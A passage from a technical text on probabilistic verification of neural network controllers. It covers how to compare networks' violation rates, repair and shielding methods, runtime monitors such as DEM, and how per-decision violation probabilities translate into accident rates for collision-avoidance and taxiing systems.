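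Guaranteed bounds can also show which of two networks is more likely to violate a property, if the bounds are tight enough. Under Gaussian sensor noise, Li and colleagues prove that the probability of violating property 2 is at most 1.53% for network 1,6 and at least 2.79% for network 3,1. The minimum from ProbStar for network 1,6 is 0.28%, so both networks can violate the property and a yes-or-no check could not have ranked them. But property 2, as Katz and colleagues wrote it, doesn't apply to network 1,6. Seven of the nine networks in this test are also on Marzari and colleagues' list of 34, and the bounds don't separate any two of those seven.

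Picking the best of many networks introduces a further error. Suppose 34 networks all have a true violation rate of 2.5%, and an engineer tests each on 1,000 random inputs. The lowest of the 34 estimates will typically be around 1.5%, just by chance. The engineer should therefore test the selected network again on fresh inputs and report only the new estimate.

### Testing both networks on the same inputs

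Two networks that learned from the same table may well fail on many of the same inputs. Those shared violations raise both rates but say nothing about which network is better, since

rate of B − rate of A = P(only B violates) − P(only A violates).

In an invented example, two candidate networks, A and B, process the same 100,000 random inputs. Both violate the property on 2,000 inputs, only A does on another 100, and only B does on another 200. The violation rates are therefore 2.1% for A and 2.2% for B. If each network had received its own random sample, this gap would be weak evidence of a real difference, because two equally good networks would differ by at least as much about one time in eight. With shared inputs, the engineer can look only at the 300 inputs on which the networks disagree. If the networks were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least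 as uneven as 200 to 100 would occur less than once in 100 million trials. Measuring the difference as precisely with separate samples would take about 1.4 million inputs per network.

This saving depends on how often both networks fail on the same input. If they never do, sharing the inputs makes almost no difference to the precision.

A verifier can bound the difference in the same way. Taken separately, the CountingProVe intervals for networks 2,4 and 2,7 allow the rate of 2,7 to be anywhere from 1.08 percentage points below that of 2,4 to 4.48 points above it. A program that checked the two networks together, box by box, could exclude any box where it proved that they agree on every input, meaning both comply or both violate, even if it couldn't tell which.

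Part of what such a program needs already exists. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes how PV, the box-splitting program from the earlier section on guaranteed bounds, narrows the bounds on several probabilities in parallel. PV stops as soon as the bounds prove or refute a stated relation between the probabilities. The paper applies this to fairness, where the relation is between a network's treatment of men and of women. To compare two candidates, an engineer could enter the probability that only A violates the safety property and the probability that only B does, and have PV check whether the first is smaller. PV could stop early if the two probabilities differ a lot, but might run for a very long time if they are nearly equal.

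### How traffic can reverse a ranking

Even a precise ranking holds only for the input distribution used to compute it. In another invented example, network A violates a property in 1% of the region's volume and network B in 3%. A's violations are on a busy approach path and cover 5% of the traffic, while B's cover only 0.2%. A therefore fails a third as often as B when inputs are drawn uniformly from the region, but 25 times as often in service.

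The engineer may not know the operational profile well enough to calculate either probability, but can still work out where the ranking changes. Suppose that a share w of encounters follows the traffic pattern just described and the rest are spread evenly over the region. The violation probabilities are then

A: 1% × (1 − w) + 5% × w
B: 3% × (1 − w) + 0.2% × w.

They are equal when w is about 29%. Rough traffic records might be enough to show that the real share is far above or below that, even if they could not support a precise estimate for either network.

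If every input on which A violates the property is also a violation for B, then A is at least as good as B whatever the profile. An ordinary verifier can check this by treating the two networks as one large network and searching for an input on which A violates the property and B complies. For property 2, B complies if at least one of the four turn advisories scores higher than "clear of conflict", so the check takes four searches, one per advisory. If all four return UNSAT, no change in traffic can make A worse than B on this property. The drawback is that the combined network has 600 hidden units instead of 300.

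Recorded traffic can also bias the comparison toward one network, because records from flights with A may lack the situations that B's turns would lead to. A fair comparison simulates encounters separately for each network, with the same starting positions and intruder behavior.

### Weighing different properties

The assumption that all violations are equally harmful can be false even for a single property. If all of network A's violations of property 2 led to strong turns and all of network B's led to weak ones, A might not be the better choice even if its violation rate were slightly lower.

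Ranking networks by one property can also favor a network that behaves badly on others. A network that always gave "clear of conflict" the best score would never violate property 2, but it would violate property 3 on every input in that property's region, because property 3 requires an alert when an intruder is close and straight ahead. The engineer therefore has to look at several properties together. Their violation probabilities are not directly comparable, because each is conditional on a different precondition.

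Suppose a network breaks a rule against needless turns on 2% of the inputs the rule covers, and a rule against missed alerts on 0.1% of the inputs that rule covers. These numbers are invented, since the ACAS Xu networks comply with property 3. The first rate is 20 times the second, but how often each error happens also depends on how many inputs each rule covers. If the first rule covers one input in a thousand and the second covers one in a million, the network makes a needless turn once in 50,000 inputs and misses an alert once in a billion, so needless turns are 20,000 times as common. Missed alerts are then the worse problem overall only if each one does more than 20,000 times as much harm as a needless turn.

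The standard way to combine these factors is a weighted sum:

expected harm per input = f₁p₁c₁ + f₂p₂c₂ + … + f_k p_k c_k.

Here f₁ is the probability that an input meets the precondition of property 1, p₁ is the probability of a violation given that it does, and c₁ is the average harm of a violation. If the numbers are right, the network with the lower sum is better.

The harm values are the weakest part of the expected-harm calculation. Nobody can measure how many needless turns are as bad as one collision, and aviation rules sort failures into severity classes instead of placing them on a single scale. A sum also lets improvements in a minor property offset failures in a serious one. In the example above, suppose a missed alert counts as 10,000 needless turns. A new network that halved the violation probability for needless turns, from 2% to 1%, but doubled the violation probability for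 missed alerts, from 0.1% to 0.2%, would have the same expected harm as the old one. Few safety engineers would accept that trade, and a separate limit for each serious property would prevent it.

Large weights also magnify loose bounds. For network 1,1, the upper limit that Marzari and colleagues obtained for property 3 is 2.26%, although they state that all 45 networks satisfy the property. If an engineer used that limit in the example, the term for missed alerts would be about eleven times the term for needless turns, and the result would reflect the looseness of CountingProVe's bound more than any danger from the network. A proof that the property holds makes the term zero, whatever its weight.

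The weighted sum can count the same failure twice if two preconditions overlap. It also counts each bad advisory in an encounter separately, although the harm may occur only once, and it omits any behavior for which nobody wrote a property. An engineer can avoid choosing weights only if one network is at least as good as the others on every property. Otherwise, reporting the range of weights for which each network is best is more informative than publishing a single total.

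### What an average over classes hides

Averaging over a classifier's output classes raises the same problem less obviously, because the average weights classes equally or by their share of the test set. Levy and Katz used RoMA, their curve-fitting method, to estimate the probability of failure under small random disturbances for each of ten classes of photograph.

| Class | Failure probability |
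|---|---|
| Truck | 0.610% |
| Automobile | 0.628% |
| Airplane | 0.857% |
| Horse | 1.394% |
| Deer | 1.414% |
| Frog | 1.476% |
| Ship | 1.611% |
| Dog | 2.767% |
| Bird | 2.774% |
| Cat | 2.888% |

The average of the ten is 1.64%. The same network's failure probability would be close to 0.6% if its inputs were mostly trucks and automobiles, and about 2.8% if they were mostly cats, dogs and birds.

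Levy and Katz conclude that trucks and cats really differ, partly because they consider the standard deviations within the two classes "very small". These are 4.3 and 8.8 percentage points, both larger than the 2.3-point gap between the classes. The difference between the averages is still convincing, because each average covers many hundreds of images. But the class averages hide large differences between images. The figures for cats would fit a class in which one image in ten fails under about 30% of disturbances and the rest never fail.

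The whole-class scores from gRoMA do not support a ranking of the classes. Levy and colleagues describe airplanes as significantly more robust than the other classes, but the error they allow in each score is about 13 times the 0.39-percentage-point gap between the best and worst classes. They also suggest using the tool to compare candidate networks, which would require the same images and settings for every candidate. It would be wrong to conclude from the two papers that the gRoMA network is more robust than the RoMA one, because the papers used different image samples and different thresholds (0.07 and 60%) for counting a change in confidence as a failure.

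Class differences matter most when one class is more critical than the others. Levy and Katz suggest that a user might demand high robustness for stop signs and accept less for parking signs. Suppose two networks each read ten kinds of road sign. The first fails on 1% of disturbed images of every kind. The second fails on 5% of stop signs and 0.5% of each of the others, so its average is 0.95%. The second network has the lower average failure rate, but it misreads stop signs five times as often. The failure rate for stop signs also doesn't show which sign the network reports instead, and a driver is in much less danger if a stop sign is misread as "give way" than as a speed limit.

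## Choosing what to fix, block or monitor

After choosing a network, an engineer must decide how to handle the inputs on which it fails. Retraining the network or blocking its bad outputs requires knowing where the violations occur. Monitoring requires checking whether each output is safe as it arrives. Deciding whether to continue the analysis requires only a range for the violation probability and a rough idea of the costs.

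### Retraining on the violations

The most direct repair is to retrain the network on the inputs that cause violations. Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, tried this on HorizontalCAS, a research version of ACAS Xu with public training data. Their program computes every violating input region exactly by tracing the linear pieces of the network. It picks points from those regions, pairs each with the nearest set of scores that would comply, adds these corrected examples to the training data and retrains the network. It repeats this until it finds no violations and the network's accuracy is at least 93%.

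Of the 45 networks, 11 violated at least one of three rules, and the program repaired all 11. Nine repairs took less than a minute and the slowest took 18 minutes. Changes in accuracy ranged from −0.31 to +2.25 percentage points. Yang and colleagues tracked the progress of two networks by sampling after each round to estimate the violation rate, but the repair did not use that rate.

Repairing these networks to satisfy one rule never made them violate another, probably because the three rules cover regions that are far apart. In a second test, with networks that land a rocket, a repair for one rule sometimes did cause violations of another. Two rules in that test cover neighboring regions but require opposite actions, one to stop the rocket from tipping right and the other to stop it from tipping left. The program still repaired all three rocket networks in each of five attempts, because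 it rechecks both rules after every round. An engineer who rechecked only the repaired rule could have missed the new violations.

A repair also helps only if the rule it enforces is right. The HorizontalCAS networks choose the advisory with the highest score, but two of Yang and colleagues' rules, which cover an intruder close ahead, forbid "clear of conflict" from having the lowest score. In networks that choose the lowest score, this rules out advising "clear of conflict". In the HorizontalCAS networks, it instead prevents "clear of conflict" from being ranked last, even when a collision threatens. If the experiments used the rules as written, some of the repairs may have enforced the opposite of what the original property 3 was meant to ensure.

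*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) reports successful repairs of property 2 for the standard ACAS Xu networks. In networks 2,1 to 2,4, the repaired version gives the same advisory as the original on 99.1% to 99.8% of a large grid of inputs. The original network 2,1 violates property 2 in about 0.75% of a region that makes up 1/5,000 of the input space. If the grid covers the input space evenly, a repair that changes 0.4% of the advisories affects over 2,000 times as many inputs as violated the property. Those changes may be harmless, but checking property 2 can't establish that.

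A repair can satisfy property 2 without changing the advisory. It could move "clear of conflict" from last place to fourth and leave the drone making the same needless turns. The violation rate would fall to zero with no benefit in the air, so an engineer who wants fewer needless turns should count the turns as well.

More recent work measures the effect of repair in the closed loop, meaning with the network controlling the vehicle. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) reports on five controllers for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. Before repair, between 12.2% and 33.4% of 1,000 simulated drives per controller ended in a collision. After repair, none did, and the average performance score rose by between 22% and 100%. A thousand drives without a collision show only that the collision probability is below 0.46%,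 with 99% confidence. The repaired controllers were also formally proved safe, which is stronger evidence.

Engineers can also try to lower the violation rate during training. *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (Marzari, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this for networks that learn by trial and error. When a simulated robot collides, the program draws a small box around the sensor readings from just before the collision and merges it with similar boxes. Each new attempt starts inside one of these boxes with probability ε and at a random position otherwise, and ε shrinks as training goes on. The robot thus practises the situations it got wrong, which random starts would seldom reproduce. Marzari and colleagues report significant improvements over hundreds of training runs. For the navigation robot, they used a verifier to measure how often the trained network still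 chooses a colliding action, but only inside the boxes where it had practised, so a low rate doesn't rule out violations elsewhere.

During training, a rough estimate of the violation rate is enough to show progress. Confirming that no violations remain requires a proof, because sampling can miss very rare ones, as Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli (2024) warn in *Formal Verification of DNN for Safety of Robotics Operation*.

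### Blocking outputs with a map of safe regions

A repair may leave some regions of the input space unfixed. NREPAIR, the tool in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020), divides the input space into regions and adjusts a few units for each one. It repaired 98.46% of the regions that needed repair in 36 ACAS Xu networks. The paper suggests raising an alarm whenever an input falls inside one of the remaining regions.

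Such an alarm needs a map of the unsafe regions, such as a list of boxes, so that the flight computer can compare the five input values with the edges of each box. Network 2,1 has a violation rate of about 0.75%, but the computer can't use that rate to determine whether the input it has just received is one of the 0.75%.

ε-ProVe, the box-by-box method that Marzari and colleagues published in 2024, produces such a list. It runs the network on 3,500 random points in a box. If all of them comply, it labels the box safe, and if all of them are violations, it labels the box unsafe. Otherwise it splits the box in two and tests each part, up to a limit on the number of splits. Boxes that are still mixed at that point stay off the safe list.

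The guarantee rests on a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1942, which here amounts to the earlier argument about samples without violations, applied to one box at a time. If more than 0.5% of a box consisted of violations, all 3,500 points would comply with a probability below 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about one in 41 million. A map has many boxes, and each is another chance of a wrong label. For a total confidence α over m boxes, each with at least a share R of compliant inputs, the number of points per box must be at least

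n = ln(1 − α^(1/m)) ÷ ln(R).

With α = 99.9%, R = 99.5% and 10,000 boxes, n is about 3,220, so 3,500 points leave a margin.

Marzari and colleagues mapped the safe inputs of 32 ACAS Xu networks that violate property 2. ε-ProVe labelled between 95.15% and 99.62% of the input region as safe, using 601 to 2,875 boxes and at most 28 seconds per network. Sampling gave slightly higher estimates of the safe share, from 97.2% to 99.85%. For network 3,3, which satisfies the property everywhere, a single box covered the whole region.

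The safe boxes can still contain violations. For network 2,1 they cover 97.47% of the region, and if violations filled the permitted 0.5% of each box, the boxes would hold about two-thirds of all the network's violations. In practice they seem to contain far fewer than permitted. Marzari and colleagues ran an exact counter on all 252 safe boxes of a small two-input network and found violations in only two, at rates of 0.031% and 0.049%. (Their supplement gives the permitted rate as 0.05%, but a compliant share of 99.5% permits 0.5%.) The guarantee also limits only the share of a box's volume that is in violation, so it offers little protection if traffic concentrates in that share.

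If the system blocked every input outside the safe boxes, at least 70% of the inputs blocked for network 2,1 would be harmless. Memory is less of an obstacle. The maps for all the networks tested on property 2 together contain about 58,000 boxes, which take up 2.3 MB at four bytes per number, roughly as much as the 45 networks.

For property 2, however, the flight computer can block violations in a simpler way. It already has the five inputs and the five scores, so it can check whether the intruder is distant and slow and whether "clear of conflict" has the highest score. This check catches every violation and blocks nothing else. The map is more useful before the flight, when it can show that violations occur only at certain angles or speeds, which an operator could avoid. The map also helps when the system has to steer away from a bad region before entering it.

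*Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (Marzari, Trotti and colleagues, 2025) uses maps from ε-ProVe in that way. A filter compares each command from a robot's network with the mapped unsafe areas and with the obstacles the robot's sensors detect. If the command would take the robot too close to either, the filter changes the robot's speed and turning rate as little as possible. On a real wheeled robot, averaged over ten runs, the collision rate fell from 24.9% to zero and the share of runs that reached the target rose from 72.7% to 100%. With 99% confidence, ten runs without a collision only rule out collision probabilities above 37%, or above 14% if each of the three controllers in the test made ten runs. The experiments compare the complete filter with no filter, so the improvement may come largely from the obstacle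 sensing rather than the map.

A blocked output needs a replacement, and for a collision-avoidance network the original lookup table can supply one. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes this design for HorizontalCAS and its vertical counterpart. After training, the designers list every table entry that the network gets wrong and store the correct answers in a small table on board. The percentage of entries the network gets right determines the size of the small table. If a network reproduced 97% of the 120 million situations in the thinned-out ACAS Xu table, the small table would hold the other 3.6 million. At five bytes each, they would take up about 18 MB of the 120 MB available in certified avionics. The combined system matches the original table at every entry, but its behavior on inputs between entries needs a separate argument.

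Constant blocking can also be slower and perform worse than repairing the network. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) compares a shield, which replaces unsafe actions during operation, with a repair limited to the affected part of the input space. In 12 simulated tests of 200 runs each, the shield intervened between 241 and 5,789 times. It took 1.1 to 6 times as long as the local repair and scored lower on performance in every test. Retraining the whole network was unreliable. For one obstacle, it took 29 minutes with one training setting and failed to finish within two hours with two others.

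### Monitoring each output

A map is impractical for a camera image with thousands of pixel values. *DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024) instead tests each output as the network produces it. DEM, short for DNN Enable Monitor, makes 1,000 slightly altered copies of the input, runs the network on them and counts how many receive the same class as the original. If the count exceeds a threshold, the system uses the output. Otherwise it passes the case to a fallback, in this design a human expert.

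DEM detects adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error, by checking how the network classifies their neighbors. The neighbors of an adversarial input tend to receive a different class from the input itself, while those of an ordinary picture mostly receive the same one. The size of the disturbance used to create the neighbors matters, so DEM tries 150 sizes with every possible threshold and keeps the best combination for each class. It scores each combination by giving 70% of the weight to catching adversarial inputs and 30% to letting genuine ones through.

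Katz and colleagues tested DEM on two image networks, ResNet and VGG16, using CIFAR-10 images. They discarded the images the networks misclassified, then used 80% of the rest for calibration and 20% for testing. They created adversarial versions with a standard attack program that changed each pixel value by at most 0.5%. In the table, a false alarm is a genuine image that DEM flagged.

| Class | Attacks detected, ResNet | False alarms, ResNet | Attacks detected, VGG16 | False alarms, VGG16 |
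|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 92% | 37% | 86% | 24% |
| Automobile | 94% | 35% | 87% | 35% |
| Bird | 91% | 21% | 91% | 33% |
| Cat | 91% | 49% | 89% | 50% |
| Deer | 93% | 20% | 97% | 21% |
| Dog | 91% | 44% | 92% | 40% |
| Frog | 99% | 1% | 97% | 9% |
| Horse | 88% | 35% | 87% | 26% |
| Ship | 96% | 12% | 92% | 9% |
| Truck | 95% | 14% | 95% | 20% |

An older detector called LID caught only 30% to 57% of the attacks, though it usually raised fewer false alarms. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their results as a whole do not meet aerospace certification standards.

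If a cockpit camera system classified one picture of an airplane per second, a false-alarm rate of 37% would mean about 22 unnecessary warnings a minute. Each one distracts the pilot from flying, and a pilot who has checked hundreds of false warnings may be slow to react to a real one. If one picture in a thousand were adversarial, only about one warning in 400 would be real. A collision-avoidance system may not leave time for a human check, because the aircraft are less than a second apart in the situations that property 3 covers. An automatic fallback would be faster, but it would have to handle up to half of all inputs by itself, which might make the network hard to justify.

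A second version of DEM sorts outputs into genuine, adversarial and unknown, so that a person only has to examine the unknown ones. It sets its thresholds to reach a chosen precision, which is the share of its labels that are correct. But the formula for precision treats genuine and adversarial inputs as equally common. If attacks are rare, most of the inputs that DEM labels adversarial will be genuine.

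The test doesn't show whether DEM would catch ordinary mistakes, because Katz and colleagues removed the 12% to 16% of pictures that the networks misclassified without any attack. DEM may miss such mistakes in the ACAS Xu networks in particular. An input deep inside a large violating region has neighbors that receive the same bad advisory, so DEM would count a thousand matches and accept the output. Near the border between "weak left" and "strong left", it would raise an alarm even if both turns were safe.

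### When to stop analysing

More computation is only worthwhile if the result could change what the engineer does. If a network will be retrained anyway because it breaks another rule, a more precise estimate of its violation probability won't affect that decision. If the range of possible values for the probability includes the threshold for changing the decision, more analysis may be worthwhile, depending on how serious a wrong decision would be.

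Suppose, using invented figures, that retraining and rechecking a network takes 35 working days, and that each percentage point of violation probability left in place causes 10 days of later work on complaints about needless turns. Retraining then saves time if the probability is above 3.5%. For property 2 under sensor noise, the bounds from Li and colleagues, combined with those from ProbStar, put network 2,2 between 1.96% and 7.59% and network 4,1 between 0.10% and 3.83%. Both ranges include 3.5%, so the bounds don't settle whether retraining either network would save time. Suppose also that one more day of analysis would reveal the exact probability, which would settle it.

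For network 2,2, if every value in the range is equally likely, the average is about 4.8%, so without further analysis the engineer should retrain. There is a 27% chance that the true value is below 3.5%, in which case retraining wastes 7.7 days on average. Knowing the exact value would therefore save an average of 0.27 × 7.7, or about 2.1 days. The analysis is worth doing because it takes only one day.

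For network 4,1, the average is about 2%, so the engineer should leave the network alone. The chance that the true value is above 3.5% is 9%, and if it is, leaving the network alone wastes 1.65 days on average. The expected saving from a day of analysis is therefore about 0.15 days, or a little over an hour, so the analysis would take more time than it saves.

To decide about network 2,2, the engineer can use a sample of 100,000 noisy inputs, which is precise enough and takes a fraction of a second to run. A tighter guaranteed bound isn't needed. If the result is 6%, the engineer can retrain the network. If it is 3.6%, the true value could be on either side of 3.5%, but the choice hardly matters because the two options cost almost the same.

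## From unsafe outputs to accidents per flight hour

Suppose sampling gives network 2,2 an estimated violation probability of 6%, meaning that about 6% of inputs lead to a violation. An accident rate instead measures accidents per flight hour. Converting the violation probability into an accident rate requires facts about the traffic, the aircraft and the intruder that analyzing the network alone cannot provide.

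### A chain of four factors

For a single safety property, the conversion is

accidents per hour = encounters per hour × P(region entered) × P(violation) × P(harm).

P(region entered) is the chance that an encounter takes the drone into the region the property covers. P(violation) is the chance that the network then violates the property, and P(harm) is the chance that the violation leads to an accident.

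The numbers here are illustrative. A drone meets another aircraft once every 100 flight hours, and one encounter in ten enters the input region where a rule against missed alerts applies. The network breaks that rule on 0.1% of the inputs in that region, and one violation in 20 ends in a collision. The accident rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, or one collision in 20 million flight hours.

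The network breaks another rule, against needless turns, 6% of the time. If one encounter in 1,000 enters the region this rule covers and one violation in a million leads to a collision, the accident rate is 6 × 10⁻¹³ per hour. That is about 80,000 times lower than the accident rate for missed alerts, even though the violation probability is 60 times as high.

The estimated accident rate is only as accurate as the least certain estimate used to calculate it. A mathematical proof may determine the violation probability to within a tenth of a percentage point, but if the chance of harm is a guess that could be off by a factor of ten, the accident rate could be off by that much too.

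The formula also treats a visit to the region as a single input. A drone that spends 20 seconds there, with one decision a second, runs the network on 20 inputs, any of which could produce a violation. If each input has a violation probability of 0.1%, the chance of at least one violation during the visit is between 0.1% and 2%. It is 0.1% if the network fails on all 20 inputs in one visit out of 1,000 and on none in the rest, and 2% if no visit contains more than one violation. P(harm) changes too, because 20 bad advisories in a row are much more dangerous than one.

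### One decision a second

The harshest assumption is that any wrong decision, at any moment of the flight, causes a catastrophe. At one decision a second, a flight hour contains 3,600 decisions, and the chance of at least one error is at most 3,600 times the chance per decision. A budget of one catastrophe in a billion hours, the aircraft limit that Levy and Katz cite, therefore leaves

10⁻⁹ ÷ 3,600 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹³

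per decision, or about 2.8 in ten trillion. To demonstrate this by sampling, with 99% confidence, an engineer would need about 17 trillion inputs without a single violation. At a million runs per second, that takes more than six months.

The requirement is less strict for a collision-avoidance network, because the sky around the drone is usually empty. If the drone has one 30-second encounter every 100 hours, only 30 of every 360,000 decisions can cause harm, and the allowed probability of an unsafe output in each of those 30 rises to 3.3 × 10⁻⁹.

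Later advisories can also correct a mistake. Suppose a collision requires five wrong advisories in a row. If errors are independent, five in a row are so unlikely that the allowable error probability per decision rises enormously. But wrong advisories tend to come in runs. The table shows the largest error probability per decision that keeps the accident rate at one in a billion per hour, counting all 3,600 decisions. It compares independent errors with errors that have a 90% chance of continuing into the next second, and so come in runs of ten on average.

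| What causes an accident | Independent errors | Errors in runs |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong advisory | 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹² |
| Five wrong advisories in a row | 3.1 × 10⁻³ | 4.2 × 10⁻¹² |

If a single error is fatal, the budget is ten times larger when errors come in runs, because a run of ten errors causes one accident instead of ten. The ability to recover from errors multiplies the budget by about ten billion when errors are independent, but by only 1.5 when they come in runs.

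The ACAS Xu networks are especially likely to produce runs because they are biased towards repeating the previous advisory. The length of a run depends on how the aircraft and the traffic respond to each advisory, so estimating it requires a closed-loop analysis.

### Bounding the risk of a whole encounter

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Sydney Katz and colleagues, 2021) bounds the probability that an encounter ends in a near mid-air collision. Its networks come from VerticalCAS, an open-source system loosely modelled on the part of ACAS X that tells an aircraft to climb or descend. Once a second, a network chooses one of nine advisories based on the intruder's relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, and τ, the time until the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally. A near mid-air collision occurs if they are less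 than 100 feet apart vertically when τ reaches zero.

The method needs a model of how the aircraft move. In this model, the intruder accelerates up or down at an eighth of gravitational acceleration, or not at all, with equal probability. The ownship responds to each advisory one second late, and after an alert it accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time, as a confused pilot might.

The program first divides the input space into cells, much as exact counting does with boxes. A verifier, ReluVal, finds every advisory that the network could give in each cell. If a cell has more than one possible advisory, the program splits it, down to a minimum size. This stage took 11 minutes, compared with an estimated four and a half hours for a uniform grid.

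The second stage uses a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state, the action taken and chance. Such models normally serve to find the best action. This one assumes the worst:

P(c) = max over a of [p₁ × max P(c₁) + p₂ × max P(c₂) + …].

P(c) is the bound on the collision probability from cell c, and a is any advisory the verifier found possible there. The aircraft accelerate in one of several ways, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and c₁ is any cell they could reach from some point in c if they accelerate in the first way. Cells that contain a near mid-air collision have P = 1. Since τ falls by one each second, the calculation in effect works backwards from those cells to the start of the encounter.

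For example, suppose "climb" has three possible outcomes, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the worst cells they lead to have bounds of 1%, 2% and 10%. The bound for "climb" is then 3.1%. If "do not climb" is also possible in the cell and has a bound of 6%, the bound for the whole cell is 6%, even if the network gives that advisory only in one corner.

Taking the worst case can only raise the result, so the result is a guaranteed upper bound for the assumed aircraft movements. But the overestimate builds up over 40 steps. Katz and colleagues measured how much the bound improves with smaller cells in a simplified problem where the intruder always descends at 90 feet per second.

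| Where the program splits cells | Cells | Time | Bound, 40 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only where several advisories are possible | 340,000 | 157 s | 100% |
| Also where the possible next cells differ by more than 0.1 in P | 2.3 million | 565 s | 37.2% |
| The same, with a limit of 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 3.05% |
| Also where the advisories differ by more than 0.005 in P | 12 million | 6,336 s | 2.68% |

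The networks are the same in every row, so the fall from 100% to 2.68% comes entirely from the finer analysis.

For the full problem, the bound is 6.05% from any starting state with 40 seconds to go. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. In the worst starting state, both aircraft are descending steeply and the intruder is about 660 feet below. If both are in level flight, the bound is 4.73%. Because the 6.05% bound covers every starting state, it does not depend on an operational profile of how encounters begin, but it does depend on the assumed accelerations.

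The bound is also per encounter, and it covers only encounters in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally. If such an encounter happened every 100 flight hours and one near mid-air collision in ten were an actual collision (both invented figures), the bound would allow 6 × 10⁻⁵ collisions per flight hour, about 60,000 times the budget of one in a billion.

The true probability may be lower, so this doesn't prove that the networks are that dangerous. Katz and colleagues compare the bound with simulations and with the original lookup table, and the three curves on their graphs are close together. Much of the remaining risk therefore probably comes from the pessimistic model of the ownship's response, which smaller cells cannot change. Early in the project, the analysis also exposed a bounds error in how the networks' policy was generated.

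Other closed-loop methods compute every state the aircraft could reach and report only whether the system is safe or unsafe. *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, by Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues, does this for the ACAS Xu networks by alternating between a tool that finds the possible advisories and one that moves the set of possible aircraft positions forward in time. Katz and colleagues point out that this kind of analysis marks a system as unsafe if any sequence of accelerations leads to a collision, however unlikely that sequence is.

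### From a confusion matrix to a taxiing airplane

Dividing the input space into cells is infeasible for a camera image with 216,000 values. TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network, uses such images to estimate how far an airplane is from the taxiway centerline and at what angle it is heading. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replace the camera and the network with a table of error probabilities.

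They sort the estimates into five positions and three headings, which turns TaxiNet into a classifier, and run it on 11,108 images. The result is a confusion matrix, which counts how often the network reads each true class as each of the others. This is the matrix for heading:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
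| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. For example, an airplane heading straight appears to be heading left 30.4% of the time. These probabilities go into a Markov chain, a model that moves from state to state at random. At each step, the model draws a reading of position and heading, a simple controller steers left, right or straight ahead based on that reading, and the airplane moves. The run fails if the airplane is more than 8 meters off the centerline or turned by more than 35 degrees.

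A second version adds a run-time check. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a separate set of images to extract patterns in the hidden units that are associated with large errors. The system discards any image that produces one of these patterns and takes another, and it stops the airplane after ten failed checks in a row. The check passes 82.1% of the images. Among those, accuracy is 65.8% for position, up from 62.4%, and 76.0% for heading, up from 70.0%.

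Păsăreanu and colleagues plot the failure probabilities without printing the values, but they publish the model's transition probabilities. For an airplane that starts on the centerline, heading straight, and makes three moves, the transition probabilities give the following results.

| Failure within three moves | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | 0.91% | 0.40% |
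| Turns too far | 1.71% | 0.76% |

Raising accuracy by three to six percentage points more than halves both probabilities, because a failure requires several errors. The steps have no stated length in seconds and the model leaves out the airplane's speed, so these figures can't be converted into failures per hour.

The model assumes that every image is an independent draw from a fixed distribution and that errors in position and heading are independent. The effect of treating images as independent is clearest in the chance of stopping. Under this assumption, ten failed checks in a row have a probability of 0.179¹⁰, or about one in 30 million. But if darkness or a dirty lens caused the first failure, the next image would probably fail too. If each failure had a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance of ten in a row would be 6.9%, about two million times higher.

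The model also handles rare errors poorly. The network classified none of the 2,101 images with a left heading as "right", so the model gives this mistake a probability of zero. The data only show, with 99% confidence, that it happens in less than 0.22% of cases. This mistake could make the controller steer an airplane that is already pointing left even further left. Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the failure probabilities, but the program could not get beyond three moves within two hours.

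### Errors that last

The independence assumption can hide the effect of conditions such as lighting. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network classifies the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. They built a separate Markov chain for each condition and computed the probability of failure over 40 steps. They used the worst-case distribution of starting states in which the airplane has at least a 90% chance of starting centered and straight.

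| Lighting | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Drawn afresh at every step | 30.7% |

The last row corresponds to the original method, which mixes all the images and so lets the lighting switch between bright and dark from one step to the next, unlike real daylight. The accuracy figures imply that about 43% of the images are bright. If the lighting stayed the same throughout each run and 43% of runs were bright, the average failure probability would be about 33%, close to 30.7%. But no individual run would have that risk, because an airplane faces a 3% risk in good light and a 55% risk in the dark.

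Watson and colleagues also bound the risk when nobody knows the order of the conditions. If every 20-step stretch has a failure probability of at most ε, then k stretches in a row have one of at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k.

Extending a bound on the probability of failure from one stretch to many normally requires assuming that the stretches are independent. Watson and colleagues avoid that assumption by proving that if the starting states of one stretch satisfy a certain condition and the airplane does not fail, the states at the end of the stretch satisfy it too. The bound ε for one stretch therefore also applies to the next. In bright light, where ε = 1%, the bound for 100 stretches is 63%. Watson and colleagues warn against taking the high probabilities literally, because their models are simplified.

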